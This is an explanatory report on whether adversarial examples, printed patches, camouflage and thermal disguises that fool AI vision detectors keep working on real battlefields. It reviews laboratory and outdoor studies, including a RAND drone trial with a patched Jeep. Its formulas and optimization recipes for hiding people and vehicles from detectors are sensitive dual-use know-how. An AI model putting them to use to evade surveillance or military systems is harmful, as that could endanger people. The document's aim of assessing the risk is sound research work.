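# Do laboratory attacks on AI vision and sensors work on the battlefield?

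## What is an adversarial example, and what would it mean for one to work on a battlefield?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. With images, the alteration may be a faint change to every pixel. It may also be an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern that an attacker computes to fool a model and places on or near an object. Researchers have fooled image models with adversarial examples since 2013, first models that label photographs and later ones that detect pedestrians, road signs and vehicles.

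These attacks often succeed in the laboratory, but sources disagree about whether they threaten military systems in the field. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls the danger "serious, widespread, and already here". *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, concludes that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. *SABER*, a program outline from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, describes the operational risks as "largely unknown".

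### How a model reaches an answer

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. An image classifier passes these numbers through layers of weighted sums to produce a score for each of its classes, such as "tank", "truck" or "bus". The class with the highest score becomes the label for the whole picture. During training, a program adjusts the weights over many labeled examples until the correct class scores highest. The classifier learns patterns of color and shape that went with each label in its training data, and it can fail badly on a picture that is out of distribution, meaning unlike that data. For example, a classifier with only those three classes will label a picture of a cow as a tank, truck or bus.

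An object detector finds objects in an image, draws a box around each and names its class. Many detectors score thousands of candidate boxes of different sizes, drop those below a confidence threshold and merge the ones that overlap. To hide a tank from such a detector, an attacker has to push the score of every candidate box on the tank below the threshold, whatever size the tank appears in the image. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) rank detectors as harder to fool than classifiers for this reason. Detectors also matter more to an army than classifiers do, because its images seldom show a single vehicle centered in the frame.

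### Computing an attack from the gradient

During training, a formula called the loss, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change, showing which direction raises L and how quickly. Developers compute the gradient with respect to the weights and change the weights so that L falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels so that L rises. This calculation is nearly the same as the one used in training and takes little compute.

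The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, x' is the altered one, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of L with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each value in the gradient is positive or negative, and ε sets the size of the step, so no pixel changes by more than ε.

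An invented classifier for three-pixel images, with each pixel's brightness between 0 and 1, computes the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃. It answers "tank" if s is positive and "truck" if s is negative. For the image (0.3, 0.8, 0.4), the score is 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.2, so it correctly answers "tank". A common loss when the correct answer is "tank" is L = ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which shrinks as s grows. Its gradient at this image is about (−0.90, 0.45, −0.45), with signs (−1, +1, −1). Moving each pixel by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its sign gives the image (0.2, 0.9, 0.3). The new score is 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.3 = −0.2, so the answer changes to "truck". *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the rule for linear classifiers: a step of 2|s| divided by the sum of the absolute weights turns the score into its exact negative. In this example, that step is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1.

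A change of a tenth of the brightness range is easy to see, but real images have far more pixels, so an attacker can change each one by less. If an image has n pixels and the average weight has size m, the step shifts a linear model's score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays the same. For example, if an image has 10,000 pixels and every weight has size 0.02, a score of 2 might correspond to 88% confidence in "tank". A step of ε = 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, lowers the score by 4, to −2, which corresponds to 12% confidence. Random speckle of the same strength would typically shift the score by only about 0.04, because most of the small changes cancel. A model can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail on a computed pattern that looks no worse.

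Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an image file can record, to change the label that GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. GoogLeNet was a large image classifier of the time. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. That is a large change, a quarter of the brightness range, but people can still read the digits easily. In both tests, the researchers altered image files and had full access to the models.

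Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their results arise because neural networks behave too much like the linear classifier in the example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this explanation: networks were significantly more non-linear between a clean image and its adversarial version than in random directions. The method works whichever explanation is right. But without a settled theory, nobody can calculate in advance how well a given pattern will work against a given system outdoors, so someone has to measure it.

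The method also assumes that the attacker can alter every pixel. An enemy who could do that would already be inside the defender's network and, as Zhang and colleagues observe, could do more destructive things. Researchers are therefore interested in patches, which alter a small area as strongly as the attacker likes and leave the rest of the scene unchanged.

Two other kinds of interference are easy to confuse with computed adversarial examples. One is a crude alteration, such as unusual paint, a net or tires on an aircraft's wing, which may confuse a model but was not computed against one. The other is sensor spoofing, which feeds a sensor false signals, such as counterfeit satellite-navigation signals or laser pulses. Outside the laboratory, crude methods seem to be common. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of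 fraudulent webpages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 deliberate evasions, which relied on relatively simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey used wigs to get past a face-recognition service.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

An attacker who hides a real vehicle causes a false negative, in which the detector fails to report it. A decoy causes a false positive, in which the detector reports a vehicle where there is none. An attack can also cause a misclassification, as when the detector draws a box correctly around a tank but labels it a bus.

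A hidden vehicle has to stay hidden for as long as anyone is looking, but a decoy can succeed with one brief false alarm that sends an analyst, a drone or a missile to the wrong place. Enough false alarms may also lead operators to switch the system off, and the Belfer Center report lists this loss of trust as a separate goal for attackers. Zhang and colleagues analyzed only hiding and left deception for future work, so their reassuring conclusion does not cover decoys.

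In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals. One option is to send the model many inputs and watch its answers, which is hard to do with an enemy's drone. The other is to build a substitute model, compute the attack on it, and hope the attack also works on the target. An attack that does is said to transfer between models. Real attackers probably fall somewhere in the middle. For example, they might have a good guess at the type of network but no copy of its training data.

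### How studies measure success

Attack success rate is the share of images or trials in which the attack causes the intended error. Studies calculate it differently, which can change the result considerably. Suppose a detector misses a vehicle in 20 of 100 photographs without a patch, and with the patch it misses the same 20 and another 40. A study that counts every miss could report a success rate of 60%, while one that counts only the 80 photographs in which the detector found the vehicle without the patch could report 50%. The rate also depends on the confidence threshold and on whether the unit is a single frame or a whole pass of the camera.

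Studies of detectors often report mean average precision (mAP) instead. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, meaning they have the right class and fit the object closely enough. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. To get the average precision for one class, an evaluator sorts the boxes from most to least confident, notes the precision at each correct box, and averages these values over all the real objects, counting zero for each one missed. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all classes.

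Suppose a detector misses one of four vehicles, and its boxes, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. The precisions at the correct boxes are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the missed vehicle counts as 0, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 0.69. A patch that hides the vehicle with the most confident box lowers this to 0.42. A decoy that instead adds one very confident false box lowers it to 0.44. The two attacks would matter to a commander in different ways, but they produce almost the same score. A fall in mAP therefore shows that a detector got worse, but a reader needs the separate counts of misses and false alarms to know how.

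### What a battlefield attack has to survive

Field transfer means that an attack works against a complete military system under conditions the attacker does not control. This requires several things that a digital test leaves out.

The pattern has to keep its effect after it is printed or painted and filmed by a real camera, a requirement called digital-to-physical transfer. Ink cannot reproduce every color, and light, viewing angle and the camera's resolution all change what reaches the model. Even so, the pattern can lose little of its effect. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of how to harden aerial detectors, notes that a digital patch is unrealistically sharp and looks as if it emits light, while a physical one reflects the light around it. The physical patch was still nearly as effective, leaving an undefended detector with a confidence of 0.01, compared with 0.75 for the hardened one. The test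 setting was small, and the researchers used palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors to test motion blur.

The pattern also has to work on a model that the attacker may never have seen, and keep working as the camera moves. A single success rate is least informative about the effect of camera movement. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes measuring an "operational envelope", the viewing conditions (distance, angle, height, camera settings) under which a fixed patch succeeds. It reconstructs a real scene in three dimensions from photographs, attaches the patch to an object in it and renders the result from many positions. Across 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, patches that succeeded from the view they were made for often failed outside a narrow envelope.

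Yuan and Zhang also checked their reconstructions against physical photographs in seven scenes. The success rates agreed to 99.3%, compared with 93.5% for the common shortcut of warping a patch and pasting it onto a flat image. The shortcut was less accurate than its average at close, slanting views, where it could predict high success when the real patch almost never worked. A published success rate based on pasted patches may therefore be too high for the views a passing drone would get. The reconstructed scenes were mostly static, and none was military.

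Hiding also becomes harder the longer a vehicle is watched. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 99% success rate would still let the detector identify a moving vehicle correctly once every 3.3 seconds of video on average, which they consider enough for a good algorithm to build a track. If the patch's failures cluster at one angle, the vehicle may go undetected for much longer between clusters.

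Finally, the attack has to defeat the rest of the system. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) argues that a patch which suppresses a detection in one frame may matter little if a tracker recovers the target's identity over time, and that a result from color cameras reveals little about a system that also has a thermal camera. Combining the outputs of several sensors into one judgement is called sensor fusion, and it is not unusual. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the program's ground vehicles carry cameras and lidar (a laser rangefinder that maps its surroundings), and that its drone carries color and thermal cameras. A person may also look at the picture.

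These requirements compound. Suppose a pattern survives printing and filming in 80% of cases, works on the unknown model in 80% of those, lasts through the camera's approach in 80% of what remains, and gets past the other sensors and the human in 80% of the rest. It then succeeds in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of all cases. These numbers are invented, and real rates could be much lower at one step and close to 100% at another, but a success rate from a test of one step is at best an upper limit on the overall rate.

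### Six levels of evidence

A more realistic test gives better evidence of whether an attack would work in war. The levels below run from least to most realistic.

| Level of evidence | What happens in the test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Digital images | Researchers alter image files and feed them straight to a model | Printing, cameras, weather |
| 2. Printed objects | Researchers print or paint the pattern and film it at short range under controlled conditions | Long distances, natural light, free movement |
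| 3. Outdoor trials | Researchers film objects outdoors, from the ground or the air, and run a research model on the footage | The sensors and software of a finished product |
| 4. Finished products | Someone attacks a complete system that is on sale or in service | Military equipment and tactics |
| 5. Military exercises | A team acts as the enemy and attacks a military system in the field | A real enemy's choices and pressures |
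| 6. Combat | One side uses the method against the other in war | Controlled comparison |

The word "physical" in a paper's title can cover tests at different levels of realism. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two physical experiments. In one, the researchers printed whole images that already contained the patch and photographed the prints, which tests little more than whether the patch still works after printing and photographing. In the other, they placed printed patches in real scenes, which is closer to an outdoor trial.

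Dela Cruz and colleagues divide testing into five stages: digital tests, short-range physical tests, changes of distance and camera, persistence under tracking, and attacks on visible and thermal sensors together. In their reading, most papers cover the early stages and far fewer cover all five. Their stages describe what a test measures, while the six levels describe where it takes place, so a study can rank high on one scale and low on the other. For example, an attack on a tracker with two sensors is still level 1 if it uses only image files.

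An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that most demonstrations have come from laboratory conditions, with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. Because full access favors the attacker, a white-box attack, which relies on that access, may succeed outdoors without showing that a real enemy could repeat it, but if it fails outdoors, that is strong evidence against that particular method.

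One drawback of a higher level is that the cause of an error is harder to establish. In a digital test, the researcher can run the same image with and without the pattern to confirm that the pattern caused the error. Combat usually allows no such comparison. A drone that misses a painted vehicle may have failed because of the paint, jamming, smoke, a poor camera or an operator's mistake, and the side that knows the cause has good reason to keep it secret.

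## How are physical attacks made, and how well do they work under controlled conditions?

### Photographed prints

The earliest physical tests used printed photographs. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered photographs with the fast gradient sign method, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped photos to Inception v3, a classifier of everyday objects. They used 102 randomly chosen images for each setting. With a change of 16 of the 255 brightness levels, the classifier got about 64% of the altered photos wrong. It also got 20% of the unaltered photos wrong, so the attack caused only some of the errors on the altered photos.

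Kurakin and colleagues also measured a "destruction rate", the share of successful digital attacks that stop working after printing and photographing. For the fast method, it was 12.5% with a change of 16 levels and 61.1% with a change of 2. A more elaborate method, which takes many small steps toward the class the model considers least likely, was far stronger on image files and left the classifier with 1% accuracy at 16 levels. But printing and photographing undid 72% of its successes. The researchers think this is because the method relies on subtle combinations of exact pixel values. Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the attacks, but blur, noise and image compression could undo 80% to 90% of the subtler ones.

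Kurakin and colleagues tested under conditions that favored the attacker. They had full access to the model, worked in normal indoor light and pointed the camera almost straight at the page. Markers in the corners of each sheet let their software straighten and crop every picture precisely.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reported worse results for the attacker from the same kind of test. Printing destroyed ordinary attacks that changed pixels by up to 16 levels, including the fast method, and the classifier recognized the images again. The researchers then made new patterns using a loss computed from the model's predictions for the physical version of the image. These cut accuracy to zero in many cases but worked poorly as image files. An attacker therefore has to optimize the picture that reaches the model, which can differ a lot from the file sent to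 the printer.

### Averaging over many views

A moving camera changes the picture much more than a printer does. To deal with this, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which many later attacks use. The attacker chooses a range of changes that the picture might undergo and looks for a single pattern that works well on average across all of them:

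maximize over x': E_{t∼T} [ log P(y | t(x')) − λ · d(t(x'), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original image or surface pattern and x' is the altered one. T is the chosen range of changes, t is one change drawn from it at random (for example, a rotation combined with shrinking and darkening), and E is the average over such draws. P(y | t(x')) is the model's probability for y, the wrong answer the attacker wants. d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ is the weight on that difference. An attacker who does not care whether people notice the pattern can set λ to zero.

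Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so at each step EOT draws a batch of random views, computes the gradient for each and changes the pattern in the average direction. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 for three-dimensional objects. Suppose that brightening one square of the pattern raises the attacker's score by 3 from the front but lowers it by 2 from each of two slanting views. An attacker who considers only the front view will brighten the square. The average over the three views is (3 − 2 − 2) / 3, or about −0.33, so EOT darkens it, which makes the pattern weaker from the front but stronger from the sides. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change.

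Researchers printed a turtle on a color 3D printer, with a shell pattern optimized to make the image classifier Inception v3 label it "rifle". In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labeled the turtle "rifle" 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and labeled it correctly twice. A baseball with a pattern optimized for the label "espresso" was less effective, with 59 photographs getting the intended label, 31 another wrong label and 10 the correct one. The classifier labeled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

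Athalye and colleagues again had full access to the model, and they chose the viewpoints themselves as they walked around the objects. They had optimized the patterns for any rotation, but only for camera distances of 2.5 to 3 units, a range that changes an object's apparent size by a factor of 1.2. A vehicle's apparent size grows tenfold as a drone approaches it from 1,000 meters to 100 meters. EOT gives no guarantee outside the range the attacker chose, and an attacker who must cover a much larger range may find no pattern that works across all of it.

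### Unprintable colors and lost detail

EOT makes a pattern less sensitive to viewpoint and light, but the optimizer may still choose colors that no ink can reproduce. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, discouraged this with a penalty called the non-printability score, which an earlier team had used for eyeglass frames that fool face recognition:

L_nps = Σ_p min_c |p − c|

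For each pixel p in the patch, the formula finds the nearest color c in a list of printable colors and adds the distance between them. If a gray pixel has brightness 0.9 and the printer can produce only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the pixel adds 0.1. Athalye and colleagues' printer produced colors that varied from one print to the next, so they instead included random color errors among the transformations and looked for a pattern that worked despite them.

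A camera also loses fine detail. For example, a checkerboard of single black and white pixels might have a strong effect as an image file, but a distant camera that merges each two-by-two block into one pixel will record plain gray. Thys and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, total variation:

L_tv = Σ_{i,j} √( (p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})² )

This penalty compares each pixel with two of its neighbors. If black is 0 and white is 1, every pixel in the checkerboard adds √2 (about 1.41), while a pixel in a plain area adds nothing. The penalty therefore pushes the optimizer toward broad blotches, which a camera can record from farther away. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason for the penalty. When a program shrinks a large patch to fit a small figure in a photograph, it skips some of the patch's pixels, which then hardly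 change during optimization. The penalty pulls those pixels' values toward their neighbors'.

Thys and colleagues combined the terms into one loss:

L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the detector's highest "objectness" score, its confidence that some box contains an object of any kind. The program changes the patch to lower L. The researchers chose α and β by experiment. If these are too high, the patch prints well but hides nothing.

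### Stickers and stop signs

The turtle's pattern works only on the turtle. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) wanted a sticker that anyone could print and put into any scene, so they averaged over random backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations. In their physical demonstration, the VGG16 classifier labeled a table with a banana and a notebook on it "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

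Brown and colleagues measured success rates only for patches pasted into image files, using 400 images for each patch size. For the printed patch, they chose the table, the camera position and the model, and they advised readers to keep the patch within 20 degrees of upright. The printed patch, which they had not optimized for printing, also had some effect on another developer's phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. A classifier is an easy target for such a patch because it has to give one label to the whole scene. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to report a toaster and leave the rest of the picture unaffected. If so, the patch could serve as a decoy but would not hide anything.

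Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and tested it outdoors. They suspected that simulated changes of view would miss some physical effects, so they also optimized the stickers using real photographs of signs at different distances, angles and light levels. They first photographed the sign from 15 fixed positions between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 meters) away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. An attack succeeded if the classifier labeled the altered sign "Speed Limit 45" after correctly classifying an unaltered one from the same position. Stickers in an abstract pattern succeeded from all 15 positions, and stickers that looked like graffiti succeeded from 10.

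The researchers then filmed with a phone while driving toward the sign from about 250 feet (76 meters) away at up to 20 miles per hour, and tested every tenth frame. The abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. Against a second classifier, a similar set of stickers succeeded from 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

These numbers are high for an outdoor trial, but Eykholt and colleagues trained both classifiers themselves, had full access to them, and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the average rate for the intended wrong answer fell to 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other, although the rates for any wrong answer were 90% and 100%. A car or drone also needs a detector to find the sign before it can read it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply from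 the same year, reported that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors. According to Wu and colleagues, two popular detectors, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, could still recognize the signs reliably. Eykholt and colleagues later adapted their method to attack a YOLO detector, so detectors are not generally immune, and the earlier failure reflected a weakness in the first patterns.

### Hiding people from detectors

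People are harder to hide than stop signs because they differ in shape, clothing and pose. Thys and colleagues designed a cardboard square, about 40 centimeters wide, to be held in front of the body. They optimized its pattern against YOLOv2 using photographs of pedestrians. When they tried to lower the score for "person", the pattern came to resemble a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 detected it as one. Lowering the objectness score worked better.

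When the researchers pasted patches into image files, the best one reduced the detector's recall from 100% to 26.46%. A patch of random noise reduced it to 87.14%, so covering part of the body explains only a little of the effect. Recall started at 100% because the researchers used the detector's own boxes on the unpatched images as the correct answers. They also filmed people holding a printed patch and judged that it worked "quite well", but they did not measure how often. The holder had to face the camera and keep the patch in the right place, and the patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, another detector.

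Wu and colleagues measured how much of this success remains when someone wears the pattern. They optimized patterns on 10,000 photographs of people and printed them on posters and sweatshirts. In image files, their best pattern lowered YOLOv2's average precision for people from 63.6 to 10.7, while a plain gray patch lowered it to 48.0. They then took 360 photos, including controls, of a person wearing the shirts at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. They counted an attack as successful only when the detector drew no box for the person. Sweatshirts with the pattern made for YOLOv2 succeeded about half the time against that detector but did not work well against others.

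To find out where the effect was lost, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls", printed photographs of people with small paper patches laid on top. These had accurate colors and no folds, yet the patches worked only slightly better than on the large posters. The researchers concluded that most of the loss came from the camera's processing, pixelation and compression. By contrast, the 2024 repeat of the paper-print experiment found that printing was the major obstacle. The two results may be compatible, since a printer's color errors can obscure a change of a few brightness levels but are small compared with the contrasts in a bold patch. Wu and colleagues also found that the YOLOv2 poster performed poorly when held upside down, which suggests that the pattern exploited something specific the detector had learned and that a merely colorful poster would not have the same effect.

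The sweatshirt is the most useful of these early results for judging camouflage, because its success rate was measured against a detector using real photographs. However, the researchers knew the detector, chose the distances and left out side views. They also tested only still photographs, and a sweatshirt that fails half the time would not hide its wearer for long on continuous video.

Later clothing did better in its makers' own tests. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports success rates against YOLOv2 of up to 100% when the wearer stood still and 77% when the wearer moved. Its designers accounted for curves, wrinkles, angles and partly covered patterns. Like the others, they knew which detector they were targeting.

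### Camouflage for whole vehicles

A flat patch disappears from view when the camera moves to the other side of a vehicle, so researchers compute patterns that cover the whole surface. They use a simulator because it can show the vehicle from thousands of positions. The pattern is a flat image, and a map assigns each of its points to a place on a three-dimensional model of the vehicle. At each step, a program draws the vehicle from a chosen position, places it on a simulated background and runs the detector. It then traces the gradient back through the detector and the drawing program to the flat image. This requires a drawing program that gradients can pass through, called a differentiable renderer. According to *R-PGA* (2026), earlier researchers trained a neural network to imitate the renderer or searched for good patterns with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates.

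*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports particularly strong recent simulator results and improves two steps in calculating the camouflage pattern. A distant vehicle covers few pixels, so drawing it updates only scattered points of the pattern. The program copies each point's gradient to nearby points that the drawing missed. Gradients from different views can also conflict. The program starts with the view in which the attack performs worst, removes from each later gradient whatever overlaps with or opposes the earlier ones, and averages the results.

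Liang and colleagues tested the camouflage on a simulated Audi, photographed from all around and from eight heights. At 10 meters, YOLOv3's average precision was 90.17 for the car in normal paint, 13.19 with the best earlier camouflage and 2.16 with theirs. Without the two improvements, average precision with their pattern was 11.75. Results were similar at distances from 5 to 15 meters and in simulated night, fog and rain. The pattern also worked on five detectors they had not used to compute it, where average precision was between 6.28 and 28.25. They describe their advantage over earlier work as a gain in "attack success rate", but the figures are differences in average precision, which does not measure how often the car went undetected.

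The attack was weakest from ground level, where average precision was 12.53. The researchers attribute this to the tires, which the camouflage did not cover. At 60 degrees above the horizon, average precision was zero, but YOLOv3 scored only 45.30 there even for the normal car. Part of the camouflage's success from above is therefore due to YOLOv3 being poor at recognizing cars from that angle. A drone's detector, trained on aerial images, might not have this weakness.

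For their physical test, Liang and colleagues printed the pattern for 1:24 scale model cars, about 20 centimeters long. The pattern worked less well than in the simulator and was again weakest at low angles. They knew the car's exact shape, kept its surface clean and took both the training images and the main test images from the same simulator. None of the six detectors is newer than 2021, and the researchers did not test vision-language models, which take in images and text and respond in text. Their results are thus weak evidence about the models a new military system might use.

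*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites earlier research showing that an attack's maximum performance depends largely on how well the simulator's renderer reproduces real scenes. An attacker who models mud, dents or reflections poorly will therefore optimize the attack for a vehicle that looks different from the real one.

Researchers have begun to test attacks at full size. For *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), they printed a pattern made in a simulator and stuck it to a real Audi. Their target was BEVFormer, a model that combines several camera views into a map of the surroundings seen from above. They photographed the car in normal paint, in an earlier team's camouflage and in their own. They measured success as the share of vehicles detected in normal paint that the model missed in camouflage.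 Using a full-size car removes the doubts about scale, but the researchers had full access to BEVFormer while they computed the pattern.

### Patterns for thermal cameras

Printed colors have little effect on a thermal camera. *AdvDyn* (2026) explains that these cameras record the radiation a surface emits, while attacks designed for visible light change the colors it reflects. A thermal pattern needs areas that appear hotter or colder than their surroundings.

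The radiation from a surface depends on its temperature and its material:

M = e · σ · T⁴

M is the power emitted per square meter, T is the temperature in kelvins and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, e, is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of the power that a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature. At 300 kelvins (27°C), a cloth with an emissivity of 0.95 emits about 436 watts per square meter, and a shiny film with an emissivity of 0.10 emits about 46. The film therefore looks much colder than the cloth at the same temperature. It also reflects radiation from its surroundings, so its appearance depends on whether it faces a cold sky or a warm wall.

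Attackers can change how a surface appears to a thermal camera by altering its temperature or its emissivity. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists boards fitted with small light bulbs, clothing with patches of insulating material, and boards made from materials of different emissivity. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that bulbs and heating films are hard to use for long because they need power and careful control. It also describes a more basic weakness in most thermal attacks, which are optimized for one particular person, pose, size or video frame and often lose their effect when the person moves, the clothing folds or the camera changes position.

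*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes a larger test of clothing designed to fool detectors that use a color and a thermal image together. Five volunteers wore the clothing in groups of two to four. The researchers filmed them with a phone and a thermal camera, and took one pair of images per second from the 116 videos, for a total of 5,220 pairs. For comparison, volunteers also wore ordinary clothes or clothes with random patterns, or held a patch from an earlier attack. The researchers report that, across various scenes, angles and distances, their clothing evaded several detectors that combined the two images in different ways.

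This is better evidence than a single posed photograph, and it shows that adding a thermal camera does not automatically defeat a patterned disguise. But the 5,220 pairs came from 116 videos of about 45 seconds each, and pictures taken a second apart are often nearly the same, so there were far fewer independent trials than pairs. The researchers also chose the cameras and worked with cooperative volunteers. They left two rival methods out of the physical comparison because special materials such as low-emissivity films were hard to get. An army trying to hide vehicles would have a harder task, because engines, exhausts and sun-warmed armor can change a vehicle's heat pattern within minutes.

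## What happens when patches are tested outdoors and from the air?

A drone views a vehicle from much farther away than the cameras in most laboratory tests, and the people hiding the vehicle cannot choose the drone's height or angle. Few researchers have tried printed patches under these conditions. *CBA* (2023), which proposes attacking aerial detectors through the background around a target, describes physical attacks in this field as "somewhat scarce". Outdoor trials have had mixed results. A RAND team found that patches on a Jeep had almost no effect, while other researchers report that patches on car roofs greatly lowered a detector's confidence.

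### RAND's case against hiding patches

Zhang and colleagues wrote their RAND report for program managers and intelligence analysts in the US Department of Defense. They imagined US forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. People can look at only a small share of the data, so AI sorts it and people check what the AI flags. The enemy tries to keep the AI from flagging the asset. The researchers asked what the enemy would need to know, how well the attack would work, and whether an ordinary trick would hide the asset with fewer resources.

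They conclude that attacks meant to cause missed detections are "possible in theory but infeasible in most cases". They reproduced many published attacks but not all, and they suspect that some results in the literature were cherry-picked. They still advise the department to keep reproducing new attacks, because the methods change quickly.

Part of the case rests on radar and speech. In radar images of military vehicles, the researchers added the simulated reflection of a foot-wide metal corner reflector to the center of each vehicle. The detector's mAP fell from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its mAP back to 56%. For speech, a computed change to the recordings lowered a speaker-identification model's accuracy from 82% to 70%, while simply reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32%. This comparison is unfair to the computed attack because it targets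 models that transcribe speech, and the researchers tried it on one that identifies speakers.

### The Jeep trial

The camera part of the study included an outdoor trial. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes it in more detail than the report does. The team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in Kern County, California, while a professional photographer's drone followed it. They put printed patches, the main ones four feet (1.2 meters) square, on the Jeep and on the ground along its route. The drone recorded 22 video sequences between ground level and 400 feet (about 120 meters), mostly at 400 feet and almost all at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Sunlight glared off the Jeep, its wheels threw up dust, and trees sometimes hid part of it.

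The researchers attacked three versions of the detector Faster R-CNN, with full access to each. They had trained one on satellite images, one on photographs from aircraft and one on drone photographs of a Humvee in the desert. Patches added to the image files cut what Zhang and colleagues call detection rates to nearly zero.

Outdoors, all three detectors drew a box around the unpatched Jeep in most frames. None had a "Jeep" class, and the satellite detector often labeled the Jeep a building. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patches kept the detectors from boxing the Jeep correctly when the drone flew low, but the effect stopped above about 100 feet (30 meters), where the camera could no longer record the patterns clearly.

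Hartnett and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". They could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. The two publications seem to describe the same flights, and the example frames suggest that they disagree mostly because they define success differently. In the report's frames from 100 feet, the detectors put one box around the unpatched Jeep and two boxes on the patched one. Zhang and colleagues count this as a disruption because neither box fits the whole vehicle. Hartnett and colleagues were looking for the effect the patches had in image files, where the detectors put a crowd of false boxes inside the patch and none on the real objects nearby, so two boxes on one Jeep did not meet their standard.

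By either account, the patches did not hide the Jeep. A person watching the screen would have seen the detector mark it twice. Neither publication gives the share of frames in which the patches changed the result, and Hartnett and colleagues say some of their evaluation was qualitative. The 100-foot limit is a rough estimate because most of the footage was shot from 400 feet.

### Did the patches hide anything in image files?

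The digital results are also weaker than "nearly zero" suggests. Zhang and colleagues use "detection rate" to mean mAP, which falls both when a detector misses objects and when it draws false boxes. Hartnett and colleagues also report average recall, which helps to separate the two errors. The table gives mAP first and average recall second, for the larger of their two patch sizes.

| Image files | Satellite detector | Aircraft detector | Humvee detector |
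|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Random patch | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Computed patch | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

Against the Humvee detector, the computed patch sharply reduced mAP but hardly changed recall. The patch worked mainly as a decoy, since the detector still found nearly as many Humvees as before but also reported many objects that did not exist. For example, if a picture contains one vehicle and the correct box ranks below 40 false ones, precision at the correct box is 1/41, or about 0.02. Recall in this test counts up to 100 boxes per image, so a strict confidence threshold might have removed some of the correct ones.

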